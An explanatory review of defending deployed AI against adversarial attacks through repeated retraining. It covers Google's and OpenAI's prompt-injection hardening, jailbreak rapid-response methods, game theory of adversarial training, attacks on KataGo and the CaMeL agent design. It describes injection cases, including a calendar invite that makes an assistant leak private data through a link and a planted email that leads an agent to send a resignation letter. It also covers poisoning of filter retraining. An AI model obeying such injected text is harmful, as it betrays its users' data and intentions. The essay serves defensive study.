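Companies must defend agents already in use before they have a perfect training set. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google handles new attacks on the version of Gemini that works inside Gmail, Docs and other office programs. Google learns of attacks from its own testers, automated attack tools, outside researchers it rewards, and public sources. Staff reproduce each attack, check that it isn't a duplicate, classify it by technique and effect, and assign someone to deal with it.

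Some fixes need no training. Google keeps a central set of rules that determine, for example, which links the assistant may display, which tools it may use one after another, and when it must ask the user for confirmation. Staff can change these rules through a configuration update, and they can also block a specific pattern of text. Gavish says such fixes are faster than retraining a model.

Retraining comes later, after a program has generated many variants of the new attack and staff have divided them into training and test sets. Staff use these sets to retrain the classifiers that screen incoming material, to rewrite the instructions given to language models that act as guards, and to harden Gemini itself.

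Suppose a researcher reports that hidden text in a calendar invitation can make Google's assistant put private information into a web link. Google could almost immediately stop the assistant from displaying that kind of link. But the assistant would still follow the hidden text, and the attacker could try to get the data out by email instead. Training the model to ignore such text would address the cause, at least for attacks similar to the variants used in training.

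Google tests each improvement by attacking several Workspace programs with and without it. Gavish reports that hardening has made attacks less successful without making Gemini less efficient, but gives no numbers. The tests as described use newly generated attacks, which are the right way to see whether a fix works but could miss damage to the model's resistance to older attacks. Image classifiers suffered this damage when Dai and colleagues updated them on the newest attack alone.

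OpenAI has a similar process for Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained an attacker by reinforcement learning and let it test each draft attack in a simulator. The attacker could read the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. One of its attacks was an email planted in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead.

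After the attacker found a new class of injections, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on them, released it to all Atlas users, and strengthened the safeguards around the model. It also uses records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions the model receives. OpenAI doesn't say how long the update took or how much it reduced the success of the new attacks. It expects that prompt injection will never be completely solved and compares it to scams aimed at people.

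OpenAI's own attacker found this class of attacks first, so the company could prepare the fix before it knew of anyone using them. This removes the delay between an attack's first use and its discovery, but only for attacks that the company's tools find before anyone else does. For the rest, OpenAI looks for signs of real attacks across its services and feeds the techniques it sees into the same process.

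### Responding to a few examples

Blocking a pattern of text is quick, but attackers can reword their attacks. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured how well several quick fixes hold up. They studied jailbreaks instead of injections and imagined a company that has seen only a few successful examples of each technique. A language model generated 1,000 variants for each technique, and five methods used these variants to improve the defence:

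- writing text patterns to block;
- retraining a language model that screens incoming requests;
- training a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the requests;
- showing the screening model the most similar known attacks;
- adding a protective sentence to each request.

Peng and colleagues tested these against six attack techniques on three language models. Retraining the screening model worked best. After a single example of each technique, it cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, which would lower a 50% success rate to about 0.2%. Text patterns cut the success rate by a factor of more than 15.

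They then changed the attacks, such as by hiding a request in a different code from the one in the examples. Against these variants, the retrained screening model still reduced the attacks' success rate more than 15-fold, from 50% to about 3% in the same example. Text patterns lost much more of their effect than the retrained model did. This supports Google's approach of using a pattern first to gain time, then retraining to cover the variants.

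All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests. Retraining increased these refusals the least, partly because Peng and colleagues adjusted the model's threshold to keep refusals at their old level. Generating more variants from each example also helped a great deal, and it requires computing time, which is easier to get than new attacks.

The method is fast because it doesn't change the main language model. It suits jailbreaks, where the system can reject the whole request. For injections, it has the same problem as the filter that discarded suspicious tool outputs, because blocking an email also blocks whatever the user needed from it. Peng and colleagues also assume that the company can recognise a successful attack afterwards, even if not in time to stop it.

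*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that two attack programs that adapt to their target defeated two fixed defences against jailbreaks, and proposes a defence that keeps learning from every attack it meets. *Rapid Poison* (2026) shows that attackers can also exploit learning from attacks. When a model writes variants of attacks to retrain a filter, a malicious example can corrupt the variants so that the filter blocks 98% of harmless requests on a chosen subject. Using a model hardened against injections to write the variants reduced that rate to 0%.

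Hardening a model also involves deciding who can see the attack examples. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, studied this using 563,349 attack records from Tensor Trust, an online game from 2023 and 2024. Players wrote instructions to protect an account guarded by a language model, tried to break into other players' accounts, and could read every attack on their own account. When a successful attack prompted a player to change the defence, the success rate of later attacks from the same family fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to the trend for other players.

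But the players also copied what they had read. When an attack beat them, they used it against someone else within a week 10.0% of the time. They did the same with only 0.03% of similar attacks that were circulating at the time but had never reached them. Most of the copying came from players who were already attacking others, and the game rewarded them for it, so the rate would probably be much lower among ordinary companies.

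Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest describing the technique to victims without giving them the full text. A description may be enough for someone who can change a rule or rewrite an instruction. But Peng and colleagues' method needs at least one complete example, so whoever retrains the filter would still have to see the attack.

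## Whether repeated retraining reaches a stable defence

After an owner retrains a model against one attack, attackers can study the new model and find another, and the owner may then retrain again. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on an opponent's choices, can show whether this process has an end point, but experiments are needed to show whether retraining reaches it in practice.

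### A cycle between two models

Suppose a defender has two models and an attacker has two attacks. The table gives invented figures for how often each model resists each attack.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 5% |
| Model 2 | 10% | 60% |

If the defender starts with model 1, the attacker uses B, which fails only 5% of the time. The defender switches to model 2, against which B fails 60% of the time. The attacker then switches to A, which fails only 10% of the time. The defender returns to model 1, the attacker returns to B, and the cycle repeats. The defender always picks the best model against the latest attack, but loses the gain when the attacker switches again.

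A defender who stops switching and keeps model 2 can count on only 10%. Picking a model at random for each input works better. If the defender picks model 1 with probability p, the average resistance is

against A: 70p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 60p
against B: 5p + 60(1 − p) = 60 − 55p.

The two are equal when p is 50/115, or about 0.43, and resistance is then about 36% whichever attack the attacker chooses. If the attacker also randomises, using A with probability 0.48, resistance is the same 36% for both models. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is called mixed if it involves random choices and pure if it doesn't.

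The 36% figure applies to a single attempt. An input that fools only model 1 gets through 43% of the time, so an attacker who can send it five times has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once.

A third model that resisted both attacks 50% of the time would beat the random mixture. Defenders replay old attacks during updates to try to produce such a model. But a defender who looked only at the latest attack would switch from it to model 1 as soon as the attacker used A, because model 1 resists A 70% of the time. The cycle therefore comes partly from ignoring old attacks.

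### Why the latest attack can mislead

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) found a similar cycle for linear classifiers. The experiment used data like those of Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature (here right 70% of the time) and about 2,000 weak features that each leaned by 0.01 towards the right class. The attacker could shift each feature by 0.02.

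The attacker shifts the feature's average from +0.01 to −0.01, so a classifier trained on the altered data gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then shifts the average the other way, to +0.03, and the next classifier gives the feature a positive weight again. Balcan and colleagues proved that if there are enough weak features, the weights never settle. Yet the game has an equilibrium, in which the attacker shifts each weak feature's average to zero and the classifier ignores the feature.

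Alternating between attack and retraining gave a classifier with 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. A second method put a formula for the worst alteration directly into the training loss, so that training accounted for how the attack changes with the weights. This gave 70% for both. Such a formula exists for linear classifiers but not for deep networks.

The size of each update also mattered. On handwritten zeros and ones, alternating training did about as well as the other method when it took one small step per round, but its robust accuracy fell by almost 20 points when it took two more. Ordinary adversarial training also takes one small step per attack, whereas retraining a deployed model until it fits a newly published attack is closer to the version with extra steps.

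### What the theorems prove

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that one version of the game has no pure equilibrium. In this version, there are two classes, and inputs of either class can occur anywhere. The attacker can move each input a limited distance but incurs a small penalty for doing so, so it moves only inputs that it can push across the decision boundary.

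Suppose the inputs are points on a line and the classifier labels everything to the right of zero positive and everything to the left negative. The attacker pushes nearby positive points to the left of zero and nearby negative points to the right. The strip just right of zero now holds only negative points, and the strip just left of it only positive ones. The defender's best response is to swap the labels in both strips, which defeats the old attack. The attacker then needs a new attack, and the same argument applies to whatever classifier comes next.

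This proof depends on the penalty. Without it, the attacker loses nothing by moving every point as far as possible towards the boundary. In an example with two bell curves, the original boundary is still the defender's best choice, so the game has a stable outcome, though a poor one for the defender.

The assumption that either class can occur anywhere is also doubtful for photographs, because Yang and colleagues measured wide gaps between classes in CIFAR-10. So the theorem of Pinot and colleagues doesn't rule out a stable defence for images. It also doesn't show how hard each new attack would be to find.

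*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) studies a game in which both sides can randomise. In its example, negative points sit at 0, positive points are split equally between −1 and +1, and the attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier calls only points near −1 and below positive, and another does the same for points near +1 and above. Each has a robust accuracy of 0%. A defender who chooses between them with a coin flip gets 25%, because the attacker must move each negative point left or right and guesses wrong half the time. If the attacker also picks the direction with a coin flip, neither side can improve by changing its strategy alone.

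They proved that such games have approximate equilibria, in which the defender comes as close as desired to the best possible result, if the loss is bounded and meets a continuity condition. The usual count of mistakes meets that condition for typical two-class neural networks. If the defender chooses from a finite list of classifiers, an exact equilibrium exists. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) also proves that an equilibrium exists, mostly for problems with two classes.

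An equilibrium can still be a bad result for the defender. In the coin-flip example, three quarters of the answers are wrong. Finding the equilibrium can also take a long time. For a list of L classifiers and a loss between 0 and 1, Meunier and colleagues' method is guaranteed to come within

2√L / √T

of the best mixture after T rounds, if someone can compute the worst attack exactly in every round. With two classifiers, guaranteeing a gap of at most one percentage point takes 80,000 rounds. A company that retrained every week would need about 1,500 years, though the guarantee is a worst case and the method may get there much sooner.

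### Random mixtures in practice

Pinot and colleagues also proved that, if the attacker doesn't randomise, mixing any single classifier with the best response to the attack on it gives a better worst-case result than using that classifier alone. To test this on CIFAR-10, they hardened one network, then trained a second on images altered to fool the first. The mixture had 55% accuracy under PGD, compared with 42% for the hardened network alone.

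The gain disappeared under a better attack. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the usual attack on a mixture, which averages the gradients of its networks, can miss obvious weaknesses. Suppose a shift to the right fools one network and a shift upwards fools the other. The average points diagonally, and a diagonal shift within the attack's size limit may fool neither network, even though a shift to the right would have worked half the time.

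Their own attack targets the networks one at a time and keeps a change only if it doesn't raise the mixture's accuracy. For one CIFAR-10 mixture built by Pinot and colleagues' method, it cut accuracy from 61.1% to 40.7%, below the 45.7% of the hardened network alone. In their tests the best policy was to use the hardened network every time. The mixture's second network had only ordinary training on altered images, so it probably resisted attacks aimed directly at it poorly.

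Meunier and colleagues hardened all the networks in their mixtures, but gained only slightly more than one point over a single network and needed 4 to 12 times the training time. They tested with a gradient attack adapted to mixtures, so even this gain is uncertain. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that a second group also broke Pinot and colleagues' mixture, but it derives conditions under which mixtures help. The theorems still hold, but nobody has a way to build the networks they require with little computation.

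### Models that change while in use

Robust accuracy is an average over test images, but a real attacker can find one mistake and repeat it. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) argued that any fixed model is therefore a "sitting duck". Suppose a classifier gets 2% of ordinary images wrong and an attacker can submit 10,000. The attacker needs about 50 tries to find a mistake and can then repeat it 9,950 times, for a total error rate of about 99.5%. To keep the total error rate to 5%, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of about 0.01%.

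A model that answers randomly but never changes is only a partial defence. If it gets some input wrong more than half the time, an attacker can search for that input and keep using it. Goodfellow concluded that the model must keep changing after release. As a deliberately simple example, he proposed a classifier that remembers every input and refuses to answer when it sees one again, so the attacker has to keep finding new mistakes.

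Goodfellow himself raised several objections. An attacker could add a little noise to each copy of an input, and the defender would then have to reject near-copies as well. Legitimate users often send identical inputs, such as a newsletter that passes through the same spam filter thousands of times. An attacker with a copy of the model could prepare 10,000 different inputs that cause mistakes and get an error rate of 100%. He hoped that future models would change unpredictably enough for an attacker's copy to go out of date.

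His most serious objection is that training updates are unreliable and can ruin a model, and nobody can verify in advance that a training method will keep producing good models. If a model changes every hour, there is little time to test it for lost protection or poisoned data. He expected that constantly changing models would also need limits on how many inputs each user can send, the option to refuse an answer, and people to label suspicious inputs.

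How much repeated mistakes matter depends on the setting. Someone trying to pass off a fake photograph as real can upload hundreds of versions from anonymous accounts until a detector accepts one, then spread that version widely. Someone trying to fool a face recognition system at a guarded entrance risks arrest with each attempt.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

The board game Go provides the most direct test of repeated retraining. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, uses a neural network to guide a search through possible moves. The amount of search is measured in visits, and 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

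*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained only to beat KataGo. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then captures the ring. KataGo misjudges this danger. The "cyclic" attack won 97% of games at 4,096 visits and could still win at 10 million. Amateurs can beat the opponent, and a human expert learned to carry out the attack without a computer.

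Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already adopted one of them, starting a small share of its training games from hand-made cyclic positions. For another, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an opponent in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network. They then trained new opponents against each defended program:

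| Defended program | New opponent | Visits | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
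| Nine rounds of retraining | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The hand-made positions stopped the original opponent completely, but new versions of the cyclic attack still worked. The gift attack, which was also new, worked too. In it, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the cyclic opponent in the second row won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits. KataGo's developer then added positions from both attacks to the training data, but the next cyclic opponent won 56% at that level of search.

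In the nine-round experiment, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest opponent. With enough search, each new version usually beat that opponent and all the earlier ones. KataGo therefore didn't cycle like the defender with two models, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round. But it kept losing to new variants of the cyclic attack, which differ mainly in the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against.

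Whether attack or defence takes more computing depends on whether KataGo's original training is counted. Training the ninth-round opponent took only 26% as much computing as training the program it attacked. That figure must include the original training, because within the nine rounds the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defences. Building a strong program thus takes a lot of computing, but once it exists, fixing a known weakness takes much less than finding a new one.

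Later work has mostly proposed ideas rather than tested them. Tseng and colleagues cite a 2024 program that combines convolutional and transformer layers and handles cyclic positions better, but is still vulnerable. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a training method for chess programs that seeks out positions the network misjudges so that the next round of training can correct the errors. This could make training more varied, but a program searching for its own mistakes may never create the strange positions that a dedicated opponent would. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a whole population of opponents, or using methods that approximate a Nash equilibrium, which have worked in the board game Stratego.

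### How far Go resembles other settings

Go should favour the defender. The rules limit the attacker to legal moves, the programs are far better than people, and playing well doesn't conflict with playing robustly. Go also has no chance or hidden information, so a perfect strategy exists in principle. The lack of an equilibrium in Pinot and colleagues' game therefore can't explain KataGo's losses. The difficulty is learning a general rule from many examples of the same trick.

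In other ways, the experiments favoured the attacker. The opponents could play as many training games as their computing budget allowed against a copy of KataGo that never changed, and could query its network on any position. This resembles attacking a downloaded malware detector more closely than attacking an online service, which can limit queries, block suspicious accounts and update its model during an attack.

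The rules of Go also stay the same, whereas malware authors gain new system functions to exploit and language-model agents gain new tools. A defence that eventually worked in Go might therefore not keep working in those settings. Some failures in Go may also not occur in image classifiers and malware detectors, because they learn from outside data, while KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself.

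### Three views of the long run

Retraining may make successful attacks steadily rarer and harder to find, even if it never eliminates them. The falling success rates of GPT-Red's attacks fit this view. So does the separately trained Go opponent, whose win rate was stuck at 4% against a program using 4,096 visits after about 1,400 days of computing on one graphics processor. Many attackers would give up or choose an easier target long before that. But once someone has found an attack, others may be able to copy it with very little effort until the next update.

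A more pessimistic view is that attackers can always find new attacks. New opponents beat every defended Go program, mostly with variants of a trick it had already been trained against many times. If training on so many examples doesn't teach a network to recognise a ring of stones, training on past prompt injections seems unlikely to protect against the next one. However, nine rounds of retraining are too few to show that new attacks will always be found. Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might work, if researchers can find them more efficiently.

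Others would base security on limits that hold even when the model is fooled. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, which does this for language-model agents. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another reads emails and other outside material but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before any action.

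Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested in his last email. The program takes Bob's address from the user's contacts, and the second model extracts only the document's name from the email. A hidden instruction to send the document to someone else has no effect, because the recipient is already fixed. The email could still name a confidential file, so a rule might allow the agent to send only files that Bob already has permission to read.

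Unlike a certificate, these limits restrict the damage a wrong answer can do. They don't help much when the answer itself is what matters. A hidden instruction can still distort a summary, and a malware detector that calls a malicious file harmless has still failed, although running new files in isolation would limit the consequences. Someone also has to write the rules, and strict rules block some legitimate tasks or require user approval so often that people stop reading the requests.

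These views are partly compatible, since a company can both retrain its model and restrict what the model can do. Knowing how the computing needed for a new attack changes over many rounds of retraining would help the company decide how much to spend on each. After each update, an independent team could train new attackers until they reached a fixed success rate, and record the computing used. A rise from 100 to 200 to 400 processor-days over three rounds would support the optimistic view, while roughly flat figures, such as 100, 110 and 95, would support the pessimistic one.

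In Go, nine rounds of retraining increased the computation needed to learn to beat KataGo at 4,096 visits, but not at 256. At 256 visits, the separately trained opponent was winning more than 60% of games after 500 processor-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended KataGo.

Another useful measure is the share of new attacks that each version resists before it is trained on them. If that share rises from round to round while the new attacks stay as varied as before, the model is learning to resist attacks beyond those it was trained on.

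Testing system limits requires a different experiment, in which the testers assume the attack has worked and choose the fooled model's outputs themselves. They would count how many harmful actions and how many ordinary tasks the limits block. The model's own robustness matters much less if the limits block nearly all the harmful actions and few of the ordinary tasks. But the owner still needs a model that is hard to fool if useful work requires the same permissions as the harmful actions.
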